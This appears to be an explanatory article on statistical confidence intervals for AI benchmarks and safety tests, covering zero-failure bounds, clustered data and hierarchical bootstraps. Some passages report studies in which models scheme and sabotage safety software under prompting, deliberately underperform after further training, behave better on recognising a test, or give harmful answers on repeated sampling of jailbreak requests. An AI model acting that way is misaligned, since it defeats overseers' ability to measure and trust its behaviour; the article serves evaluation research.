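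Much of the table depends on comparing a rate with half that rate, which Kaur chose because safety reports often claim reductions of that size. If the alternative is instead a model that practically never fails, supporting the claims about odds takes only about half as many prompts. Halving the odds at a rate of 0.001% then takes about 69,300 prompts, fewer than the 100,000 that Kaur treats as the feasible maximum. So Kaur's conclusion that no feasible benchmark can provide even this much evidence at such low rates holds for distinguishing a rate from half that rate, but not from zero.

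Kaur also calculates that, for deciding between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean test of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test of the same size with one harmful output. Both results favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. If the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all, one reproduced failure is far stronger evidence than any clean test, as Kaur agrees.

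All these figures assume independent trials. If many prompts are variants of a few templates, a model tends to pass or fail them together, which makes a result with no failures more likely at any given average failure rate. The 84 runs in the office study covered 14 tasks, with six runs each. The 3.50% limit is valid for the average over those 14 tasks, and differences between the tasks only make it more conservative. But if a model always handles a given task the same way, 84 runs provide no more evidence about office tasks in general than 14 would, and the limit rises to 19%.

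Human red-teamers often adapt each prompt to the model's last reply. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, but that one trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If it would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third. In practice, estimating the success rate against unsafe models requires a positive control, meaning a model known to have the unsafe behavior.

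*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests that gave Google's Gemini models realistic coding tasks with opportunities to weaken safety software. The tests found no scheming without special prompts. Scheming and sabotage became more common in every test when prompts gave the model a hidden goal or encouraged it to act more independently. This control shows that the tests can detect at least some scheming. The announcement omits the number of rollouts, which a reader would need to calculate an upper bound on the scheming rate.

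### What the bound leaves out

A clean test of independent prompts bounds the failure rate only for prompts of the same kind. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test prompts to real use, such a test puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose the test prompts represent 99% of real traffic and the model fails on all of the remaining 1%. The overall failure rate could then be 1.6%, even though 520 prompts without a failure give an upper bound of 0.57%. When Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

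An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and searches for it rather than drawing prompts at random. Even if the rate of harmful output is at most 1 in 174, 1 prompt in 174 could produce harmful output every time.

The bound also depends on what share of harmful outputs the judge detects. If it detects only half, the bound on the true rate doubles, from 1 in 174 to 1 in 87. Lynch and colleagues warn that their error bars don't account for the judge's mistakes, and that a model's low rate may only mean that they did not find the scenario most likely to elicit the behavior.

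A zero result also depends on which behaviors the detector counts. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a detector of covert actions that recorded a 0% rate for Minimax-M3 in a scenario where a company was about to deploy a harmful AI system. The researchers nearly dropped the model from the study because it seemed not to react. A classifier checked against hand-labeled transcripts found a response in 79% of 33 runs, nearly always an open objection. The 0% rate was correct for secret sabotage but badly wrong as a measure of whether the model reacted.

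A test result of zero harmful outputs may no longer hold after further training. A draft passage quoted in a discussion of *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, after training against scheming, did not deliberately underperform in any of 600 samples, which gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the rate. After additional training to improve its capabilities, the model deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 samples (2.3%). The researchers left the passage out of the final paper because they did not have time to fully validate the findings.

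Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, measured how often two OpenAI models explicitly reasoned that they were being evaluated. After anti-scheming training, the share of samples with this reasoning rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Apollo Research therefore cautions that the drop in misbehavior after training may partly reflect this awareness.

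### One response or a hundred

A benchmark may draw a single response to each prompt, but a user can ask the same question many times. If each response is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful response in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Inserting the zero-failure bound for $p$ gives an upper bound for $K$ attempts:

$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{upper}})^K = 1 - 0.05^{K/n}$$

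If 520 prompts with one response each produce no harmful output, this bound is 0.57% for one attempt, 44% for 100 attempts and 95% for 520 attempts. It still holds if some requests are riskier than others, because for a given average failure rate, such differences lower the share of requests that fail within $K$ attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this size in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without any rewording or other attack. With one response per request, their judge, a Qwen3 model, found no harmful answers, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. These results are compatible because, if all requests were equally risky, a failure rate of 0.7% per response would produce the 50%,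 and a test with one response per request would then find no harmful answers about 70% of the time.

Sampling more responses to each request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses will flag 39% of requests after 100 harmless responses to each. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their judge for this task, though an informal manual review estimated that about 42% of requests received a harmful answer. A cruder check, which counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, gave 100%, partly because it included incoherent text. The experiment is good evidence that a model can refuse a request once and still give a harmful answer on another attempt. But it tested only 50 requests on one old, small model, so it does not show how much testing each request once understates the risk for current systems.

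An evaluator concerned about persistent users can count a request as failed if any of its $K$ responses is harmful, and apply the bound to requests. If 50 requests produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts each, the share of similar requests that fail within 100 attempts would be at most 5.8%. Treating the 5,000 responses as independent trials would give 0.06%, but that figure bounds only the average rate of harmful responses to those 50 requests.

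### Bounds for a single prompt

The Clopper-Pearson interval can also describe a model's behavior on a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the unknown quantity as the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. Only the model's sampling is random, so repeated responses are independent and have the same failure probability, as the interval's guarantee requires. The result depends on the sampling settings. One example produced no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

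In the main experiments, each method could generate only about 1,000 tokens per setting, and ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. The upper confidence limits on the rate of harmful responses ranged from 3.8%, which corresponds to about 95 responses under the two-sided formula, to 28.4%, which corresponds to about 11. Shorter responses gave tighter limits because more of them fit within 1,000 tokens.

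When a sample contains no harmful responses, the lower confidence limit on their probability is always zero. Nazeri and colleagues replace this limit with one that does not depend on drawing a harmful response by chance. A language model assigns each possible response an exact probability, the product of its token probabilities. Their algorithm searches for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This sum cannot exceed the total probability of all harmful responses, so it is a lower bound with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. If the search misses harmful responses, the bound is lower but still valid.

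For one prompt to a small Llama model, the lower bound was about 1 in 750,000, while the upper limit was 1 in 10. The lower bound proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which a sample with no harmful outputs could not have shown. It also means that a million attempts would have at least a 74% chance of producing that output at least once. Many of the other lower bounds were too small to matter in practice, some below $10^{-20}$. In three of the experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained a term from a short list, so the proof shows that those terms can appear, not that the answer would be useful. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which outside evaluators often cannot obtain.

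The true rate for that prompt could be anywhere within a factor of 75,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.7 million responses without a failure to lower the upper limit to one in a million, so researchers use importance sampling for harms this rare.

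## Questions that share a source

The intervals so far treated the questions as independent draws, but many benchmarks consist of groups of related questions. A reading test asks several questions about each passage, a multilingual test repeats each question in several languages, and a safety test may put many harmful requests into the same few jailbreak templates. A model tends to pass or fail related questions together, which makes the standard interval too narrow even in benchmarks with thousands of questions.

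### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has $C$ clusters of $m$ questions each, or $n = Cm$ questions in total. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses a simple model in which all questions in a cluster share one random effect. For a single language model, the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$ is

$$s_{i,c} = \mu + u_c + e_{i,c}$$

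Here $\mu$ is the true average score, $u_c$ is the effect shared by all questions in cluster $c$, with variance $\tau^2$, and $e_{i,c}$ is an independent remainder, with variance $\sigma^2$. The total variance of a score is $v = \tau^2 + \sigma^2$, and the intraclass correlation $\rho = \tau^2/v$ is the share of this variance that lies between clusters. The scores on two questions have covariance $\tau^2 = \rho v$ if the questions are in the same cluster and zero otherwise.

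The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $n$ variances of $v$, and each question has $m-1$ partners in its own cluster. Dividing the total by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average score:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{nv + n(m-1)\rho v}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor $v/n$ is the variance for independent questions, and the bracket is the design effect. If $\rho = 0$, the design effect is 1 and clustering doesn't increase the variance. If $\rho = 1$, the design effect is $m$ and each cluster counts as a single question. For clusters of different sizes, Anglin recommends approximating $m$ by the average size.

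GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, shows how large the effect can be. Its authors turned existing problems into templates and generated many variants of each by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for a small mathematics model. For 100 problems from 10 templates, with 10 variants each, the design effect is

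$$1 + (10-1)\times 0.74 = 7.66$$

The true standard error is therefore $\sqrt{7.66} = 2.77$ times the value from the standard formula, and the interval should be 2.77 times as wide. The 100 problems are equivalent to $100/7.66$, or about 13, independent ones. An uncorrected interval extends only $1.96/2.77 = 0.71$ true standard errors on either side of the estimate, so its coverage is 52% under the normal approximation.

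Writing more variants would hardly help. As $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent problems approaches an upper limit of $C/\rho$, which is 13.5 for these 10 templates.

A small $\rho$ can still matter if the clusters are large. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, and Qiu estimates its $\rho$ at only 0.037. At that value, 40 tasks from a single repository have a design effect of 2.4, so they carry about as much information as 16 independent tasks.

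### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

An evaluator can estimate the extra variance from the scores themselves, without knowing $\rho$. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which combines the deviations from the average score within each cluster before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

If a model tends to pass or fail the questions in a cluster together, their deviations add up instead of canceling out, and the standard error grows. The calculation has four steps:

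1. Subtract the average score $\bar s$ from every question's score.
2. Add up these deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide it by $n$.

Suppose a model answers five questions on each of four passages and gets 5, 5, 4 and 1 right, or 75% overall. These scores differ from the average of 3.75 by 1.25, 1.25, 0.25 and −2.75. The squares of these differences add up to 10.75, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{10.75}/20$, or 16.4 percentage points, compared with 9.7 from the standard formula. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 107%, instead of 56% to 94%.

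To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the calculation to the differences between their scores on each question.

The cluster bootstrap changes only the first step of the percentile bootstrap. It draws $C$ of the observed clusters at random, with replacement, instead of drawing single questions, and includes all of a cluster's questions each time it draws that cluster. For the four passages, this gives an interval from 40% to 100%.

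Miller calculated both standard errors for three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The last three columns of the table follow from the ratio between the standard errors:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / standard SE | Design effect | Worth in independent questions | Coverage without correction |
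|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 | 93% |

DROP is by far the largest of the three, yet its uncorrected interval has the worst coverage. Miller concludes that the reading-test intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow.

The clustered standard error allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, while the shared-effect model assumes that all pairs of questions are equally correlated. Mandujano Reyes shows that the two approaches agree under that assumption. On weakly clustered pass/fail data, however, the software used to fit the model sometimes estimated a cluster variance of zero and so missed the clustering. Mandujano Reyes therefore calculated Miller's formula directly in simulations with 250 clusters, and it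 gave standard errors 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as the usual ones.

The correction works well when there are enough clusters. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, extended the clustered standard error to the F1 score and other measures of classifier performance, and tested it in simulations with 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 observations each. When all observations in a cluster were strongly correlated, the uncorrected 95% intervals often covered the true value only 20% to 40% of the time, while the corrected intervals covered it about 91% to 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were less reliable with 25 clusters.

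Hong and colleagues also tested a classifier that recognizes activities such as walking from smartphone data. The test set had hundreds of recordings from each of 25 people. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the activities, was 77.4%, compared with a required level of 75.5% chosen for illustration. Treating all recordings as independent gave a standard error of 0.4 points, and the classifier clearly passed ($p < 0.001$). The clustered standard error was 2.0 points, which left too little evidence that the classifier met the requirement ($p = 0.18$).

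### Why a few clusters are not enough

Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered standard error on small benchmarks. In their simulation, the true accuracy $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and each cluster has its own accuracy $\theta_t$:

$$d \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(1,1), \qquad \theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\bigr)$$

When $d$ is small, accuracy varies widely between clusters. The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$, which averages about 0.6. The simulated clustering is therefore strong, though weaker than Qiu estimates for GSM-Symbolic.

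Neither the simple nor the clustered normal interval reached nominal coverage in small samples. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model reached it at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues compute this interval from 10,000 weighted pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ drawn from the prior, using the same approach as for paired comparisons.

As in the unclustered case, the simulation favored this interval because it drew the true values from the interval's own prior. The Bayesian interval also did well when Bowyer and colleagues changed the distribution of $\theta$ or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%. But the fixed-accuracy tests still drew $d$ from the prior, so they do not show how well the interval performs if real clusters are much more or less correlated than the prior assumes.

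Qiu measured coverage on real model responses. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted each GSM-Symbolic problem 64 times. Each simulated evaluation drew 100 problems and 16 of the attempts at each, and the true value was the score on the whole pool. The number of problems and the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same, and only the number of templates changed. The results come from 1,000 evaluations of each kind:

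| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, standard interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The standard interval was between 13 and 14 points wide in every row, although the actual spread of the scores more than tripled. Its coverage of 51% with 10 templates is almost exactly what the design effect predicts. (The 99% in the first row exceeds 95% because 100 different templates make up a large share of the 250 in the pool, which leaves less to chance than the standard formula assumes.)

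The cluster bootstrap recovered most of the lost coverage with 20 templates but not with 10. It did much worse on SWE-bench, where Qiu drew 40 tasks from eight, four, two or one of the repositories and used the published results of 129 AI systems. The last column of the table gives the probability that some of the repositories' scores fall above the true value and others below it, if each is equally likely to do either:

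| Repositories × tasks | Coverage, cluster bootstrap | Probability of scores on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% | 99% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% | 88% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% | 50% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% | 0% |

This probability is an approximate upper limit on the bootstrap's coverage, because a resample's score is an average of repository scores and cannot fall outside their range. With two repositories, a quarter of the resamples contain only the lower-scoring one and a quarter only the higher-scoring one. The bootstrap interval therefore runs from one repository's score to the other's, and misses the true value whenever both scores are on the same side of it. With a single repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

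Miller's formula has the same flaw. If all questions belong to one cluster, their deviations from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero. The correction is then worse than no correction, since the standard interval still had 83% coverage with one repository.

The bias shrinks as the number of clusters grows. Resampling $k$ clusters reproduces, on average, only $(k-1)/k$ of the variance between them. Qiu's 10 templates came from three difficulty levels, with three or four templates at each, so a quarter to a third of the variance was missing. The variance estimate also changes a lot from one evaluation to the next because it rests on so few clusters. Adding questions from the same sources solves neither problem, because a few sources give little information about how much sources differ.

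### Degrees of freedom and hierarchical resampling

When there are at least a handful of clusters, an evaluator can allow for the uncertainty in the estimated variance. Anglin first converts the data to an effective sample size, the number of questions divided by the estimated design effect, and then reduces it further:

$$n^*_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\hat\rho}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{C-1}}\right)^2$$

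Here $t_{C-1}$ is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution with $C-1$ degrees of freedom, where $C$ is the number of clusters. It is 2.09 for 20 clusters and 2.78 for five, so the second factor reduces the effective sample size by about 12% with 20 clusters and by half with five. The evaluator then uses $n^*_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $n$ in the Wilson or Agresti-Coull formula.

For the four passages, the squared ratio of the two standard errors gives a design effect of 2.9, so the 20 questions carry about as much information as seven independent ones. Using the multiplier for three degrees of freedom, 3.18, lowers the effective sample size further, to 2.6. The Wilson interval then runs from 24% to 97%, which is appropriately wide for only four passages.

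Anglin tested these methods on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, with an average classifier accuracy of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person, the uncorrected Agresti-Coull interval's coverage was only about 65%. With 20 people, correcting for the design effect alone raised coverage to 93.0%, and also correcting for the degrees of freedom raised it to 94.7%.

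In the same simulations, Anglin compared the cluster bootstrap with the hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people with replacement and then resamples each drawn person's texts with replacement. Anglin added an imaginary person with one right and one wrong classification to stabilize both methods. With 20 people and 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one. Without the imaginary person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed below 90% when there were fewer than 20 people.

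The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals because it counts part of the variation twice. People's observed averages already differ partly because each person contributed a limited number of texts, and resampling the texts adds this variation again. In Anglin's simulation, that should widen the interval by about 10% with 30 texts per person, which happens to offset much of the cluster bootstrap's shortfall. With three texts per person, the increase is about 22%, which makes the interval wider than necessary. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for about three texts per person and the hierarchical bootstrap for larger clusters, adding the imaginary person in both cases. When a formula is available, as for accuracy, the adjusted Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval is better for larger clusters.

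These recommendations are based on a single average accuracy and a single intraclass correlation. They also require at least two clusters, because one cluster leaves no degrees of freedom.

### Taking the correlation from earlier results

For a benchmark with very few sources, Qiu estimates $\rho$ from other data and multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\hat\rho}$. For GSM-Symbolic, the estimate came from a pilot using templates based on 15 other questions. For SWE-bench, it came from the published results of 10 randomly chosen systems on the same tasks.

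With 10 templates, the standard formula gave an error of 3.4 points. Multiplying this by 2.77 gave 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. When several problems shared a template, the wider intervals had 93% to 98% coverage. On SWE-bench, coverage was 94% to 95%, even with a single repository, where the cluster bootstrap had failed completely.

The correction depends on how well the pilot represents the new evaluation. In SWE-bench, $\rho$ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems, so an estimate from earlier systems may be wrong for a particular new system, even though it suits a typical one. The GSM-Symbolic experiment used only one model, and Qiu warns that neither experiment shows that a value estimated for one model can be used for another. This matters for safety testing, where a new model may respond to a jailbreak template quite differently from its predecessor.

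A pilot also needs to cover enough sources. In GSM-Symbolic, predictions of how much the spread would grow with 10 templates had errors from −38% to +20% when the pilot covered six questions, and from −11% to +16% when it covered 15. The larger pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one 100-problem evaluation. It is worthwhile for a team that evaluates many versions of a model, since each evaluation can serve as a pilot for the next.

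The correction did not work for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. The pilot's estimates of $\rho$ for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions it included. With only 16 attempts per problem, each problem yields a single pass or fail, so it is hard to separate luck from real differences between variants. A pilot with 24 questions raised coverage to 88% and 82%, respectively. Qiu advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated. The same caution applies to safety tests that count a request as failed if any of several responses is harmful, because they use the same kind of measure.

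It is easier to avoid the problem when choosing the questions, by taking fewer from each source. Anglin calculates that 400 texts with an accuracy of 90% and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 give an interval of ±4.3 points if each person contributes 10 texts, and ±9.3 points if each contributes 50. In GSM-Symbolic, going from 5 to 10 variants per template doubles the number of problems but reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. On SWE-bench, 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

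When the pool of sources is small, the design effect alone does not predict these gains accurately. If an evaluation uses $t$ of the $T$ available sources, the variance between sources is multiplied by $1 - t/T$. Sampling eight of the ten SWE-bench repositories that have at least five tasks therefore gave a slightly smaller spread than sampling 40 tasks at random. Leaving out such corrections caused errors of 13% to 21% in Qiu's predictions for GSM-Symbolic and 25% to 35% for SWE-bench. The reduction applies only if the evaluation is meant to measure performance on the pool itself, not on templates or repositories outside it.

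### Which groups to treat as clusters

A group counts as a cluster only if a repeated evaluation would draw different groups. Qiu showed this by dividing MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each evaluation used all the problems from 12 random combinations, the standard interval had 58% coverage, and widening it by the design effect raised this to 95%. When every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the standard interval had 99% coverage without widening. The problems were equally similar to one another in both cases, but the mix could vary by chance only in the first.

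Anglin distinguishes a fixed set of people from a wider population, and says that differences between people add uncertainty only if the classifier will also process texts from people outside the set. Likewise, a safety evaluator who cares only about ten known jailbreak templates can treat them as fixed, but one who wants to know about jailbreaks in general has a sample of ten templates.

The right cluster may also be larger than it appears. GSM-Symbolic has templates at three difficulty levels, all derived from the same 100 original questions. Qiu first separated the pilot from the test data by template, but later found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test data at another level. Separating the data by original question left the results for single attempts unchanged, but lowered the coverage for pass@16 with 10 templates from 80% to 76%. Similarly, when a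 safety benchmark rewords a set of seed prompts, all versions of a seed belong in the same cluster.

Some benchmarks group their questions in two ways. If an evaluator combines each of 10 jailbreak templates with each of 50 harmful requests, every prompt shares its template with 49 others and its request with 9 others. Clustering by template or by request alone ignores the other grouping. Hong and colleagues point out that their method does not cover this case, because it requires the clusters to be independent. They suggest multi-way clustering, a technique from econometrics, but did not test it.

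## Agents that attempt each task several times

An agent that operates a phone or computer takes many steps to complete a task, and it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times, which gives the results several levels of grouping. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a Meta paper by D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), presents DigiWorld, a benchmark with four levels. It has 15 phone apps, such as a banking app and an email app, with a total of 387 task templates, such as "send an amount of money to a recipient". A configuration turns a template into a concrete task by fixing the amount and recipient, the data stored in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen. The agent makes several attempts at each configuration, and each attempt passes or fails.

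Many benchmarks have only one configuration per task. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful actions on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark of this kind, and replayed them with a script that took no input from the screen. The script passed 71.1% of the tasks and the model passed 70.6%. On DigiWorld, where the configuration changes, a replay script passed 6.9% and the model passed 45.7%. A precise score on fixed configurations can therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent handles a different screen.

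### What each level adds to the variance

Suppose an evaluator draws $T$ templates at random, $C$ configurations of each template, and runs $R$ attempts at each configuration. The variance of the average success rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{TC} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{TCR}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true success rates between templates, $\sigma_C^2$ is the variance between configurations of the same template, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a fixed configuration. Running more attempts per configuration shrinks only the last term, using more configurations per template shrinks the last two, and only adding templates shrinks all three.

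A small example with one configuration per task shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent passes half of all possible tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for a true average of 50%. The variance between tasks is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and the variance of a single attempt is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The last column of the table gives the coverage, under the normal approximation, of an interval that treats all attempts as independent:

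| Tasks × attempts | Total attempts | True standard error | Coverage if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 20 | 11.2 points | 95% |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 9.4 points | 70% |
| 20 × 100 | 2,000 | 9.0 points | 19% |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 95% |

Going from 5 to 100 attempts per task multiplies the cost by 20 but reduces the standard error by less than half a percentage point. If the 20 tasks include 12 easy ones and 8 hard ones, the score will settle near 58% however often the agent repeats them. Spreading 100 attempts over 100 tasks instead of 20 almost halves the standard error.

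As in Miller's example, an interval that accounts only for the randomness of the attempts has even lower coverage. With 100 attempts at each of the 20 tasks, its coverage is 12%.

### Resampling at every level

The hierarchical bootstrap imitates a new evaluation by redrawing each level in turn. D'Oro and colleagues apply it separately within each app:

1. Draw as many templates as the app has, with replacement.
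2. For each drawn template, resample the values of each feature that varies between configurations, such as the theme and the starting screen.
3. For each resulting configuration, resample the attempts with replacement.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the 15 apps with equal weight.
5. Repeat these steps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

The procedure never resamples the apps, because D'Oro and colleagues regard them as a curated set rather than a random sample. They use the Wilson interval for the success rate on a single configuration.

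### Coverage in the DigiWorld simulations

D'Oro and colleagues first tested intervals for a single configuration. With three attempts, which they describe as typical for computer-use agents, the Wald interval had 25% coverage and the Wilson interval had about 95%.

The researchers based the simulated success probabilities on about 19,500 configurations that three leading models had attempted. Every attempt failed in about 68% of these configurations, and every attempt succeeded in about 32%. A true success rate of exactly 0% or 100% seemed implausible for all of them, so the researchers drew each true rate from its posterior under the Jeffreys prior. For a configuration with no success in three attempts, this posterior is Beta(½, 3½), which has a mean of 12.5%.

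The Wald result follows almost entirely from this choice. When true rates are drawn this way, three new attempts all have the same outcome about 74% of the time. The Wald interval then has zero width, which limits its coverage to 26%. But real attempts had matching outcomes far more often than simulated ones. If an agent can never complete some of these configurations, a zero-width interval at 0% is correct for them. The simulation shows that the Wald interval fails for agents that sometimes succeed, but the 25% coverage it produced is not a reliable estimate of coverage on DigiWorld.

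The second simulation concerned the score for the whole benchmark. It compared bootstraps that resampled one, two or all three of the levels below the apps:

| Levels resampled | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and templates | 95% |

Each of the 200 simulated evaluations had 15 apps, 8 templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three attempts per configuration, for 9,720 attempts per evaluation. The apps' average success rates, from 16% to 62%, came from a mid-range model's results. True success rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between templates in the same app and 5 percentage points between configurations of the same template.

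These settings explain the low coverage in the first row. With 120 templates, differences between templates contribute a standard error of $25/\sqrt{120}$, or 2.3 points. The attempts contribute about 0.4 points and the configurations less than 0.1. A bootstrap that resamples only attempts therefore leaves out about 97% of the variance.

Since the configurations contribute so little, real differences between them cannot explain the rise from 17% to 56%. The more likely cause is the same double counting as in Anglin's hierarchical bootstrap, because resampling the configurations also resamples the random variation between attempts. The double counting probably also helps the full procedure reach 95% by offsetting the variance lost from having only eight templates per app.

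Double counting makes the intervals too wide when tasks are similar. In another simulation, with no differences between templates or configurations, the full hierarchical bootstrap had 100% coverage and an average width of 6.1 points. Resampling only the attempts gave 86% coverage and a width of 1.3 points, which suggests that a width of about 1.7 points would have been enough. Evaluators who use the hierarchical bootstrap on very similar tasks may miss real differences between agents.

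The 25-point figure for the spread between templates is also uncertain. The observed spread was 39 points, and D'Oro and colleagues reduced it to remove the noise due to the attempts. But with about 57 attempts per template, that noise would justify a reduction only to about 38 points. With the larger spread, the bootstraps that leave out templates would have had even lower coverage.

The simulation took its true values from the same benchmark's results and generated data with the same levels that the bootstrap resamples, so it could not reveal problems with other kinds of dependence. For example, an agent might misread a certain theme in every template of an app, which would make failures on different templates occur together.

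The 95% coverage also applies only to these 15 apps. If the success rates of possible apps were spread evenly between 16% and 62%, the choice of 15 apps would contribute a standard error of about 3.4 points, more than the templates do. The full hierarchical bootstrap interval would then cover the average success rate for phone apps in general about 73% of the time.

### The cost in wrong model choices

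D'Oro and colleagues also estimated the expected loss in success rate from relying on overconfident intervals to choose between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro for each app. Across all apps, the two models' intervals overlapped broadly. For each app, they repeatedly split the data in half to estimate the probability of picking the worse model, then multiplied it by the true gap in success rates. They counted this expected loss for each app where the difference was significant under a given method.

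The total was 9.8% with Wald intervals and 6.0% with the hierarchical bootstrap. The gap came from three apps where only the Wald intervals showed a significant difference.

This measure favors wide intervals, because it counts no loss when a method declares no winner. A company still has to use some model for those three apps and may pick the worse one. The total also appears to be a sum over the 15 apps, which would make the average saving about 0.25 percentage points per app. The experiment gives a reason to collect more data before choosing, but it does not show that better intervals alone would improve the choice by 3.8 points.

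### METR's time horizons

The best-known use of the hierarchical bootstrap in AI safety is by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work autonomously and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

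METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The bootstrap described in a research note by METR (2026) draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting values of $h$. Unlike the DigiWorld procedure, this bootstrap resamples task families, the top level, so the interval includes uncertainty from the choice of families.

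Repeated attempts at a task add little information in METR's data. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, and always fails on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that when one AI attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The share would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent given the task's length. METR's intervals account for this dependence because METR resamples whole tasks.

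METR also reran five models on the same tasks when it moved to new testing software. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, and both 95% intervals ran from about 1.7 to 21 hours. Almost all of the intervals' width must therefore come from the choice of tasks.

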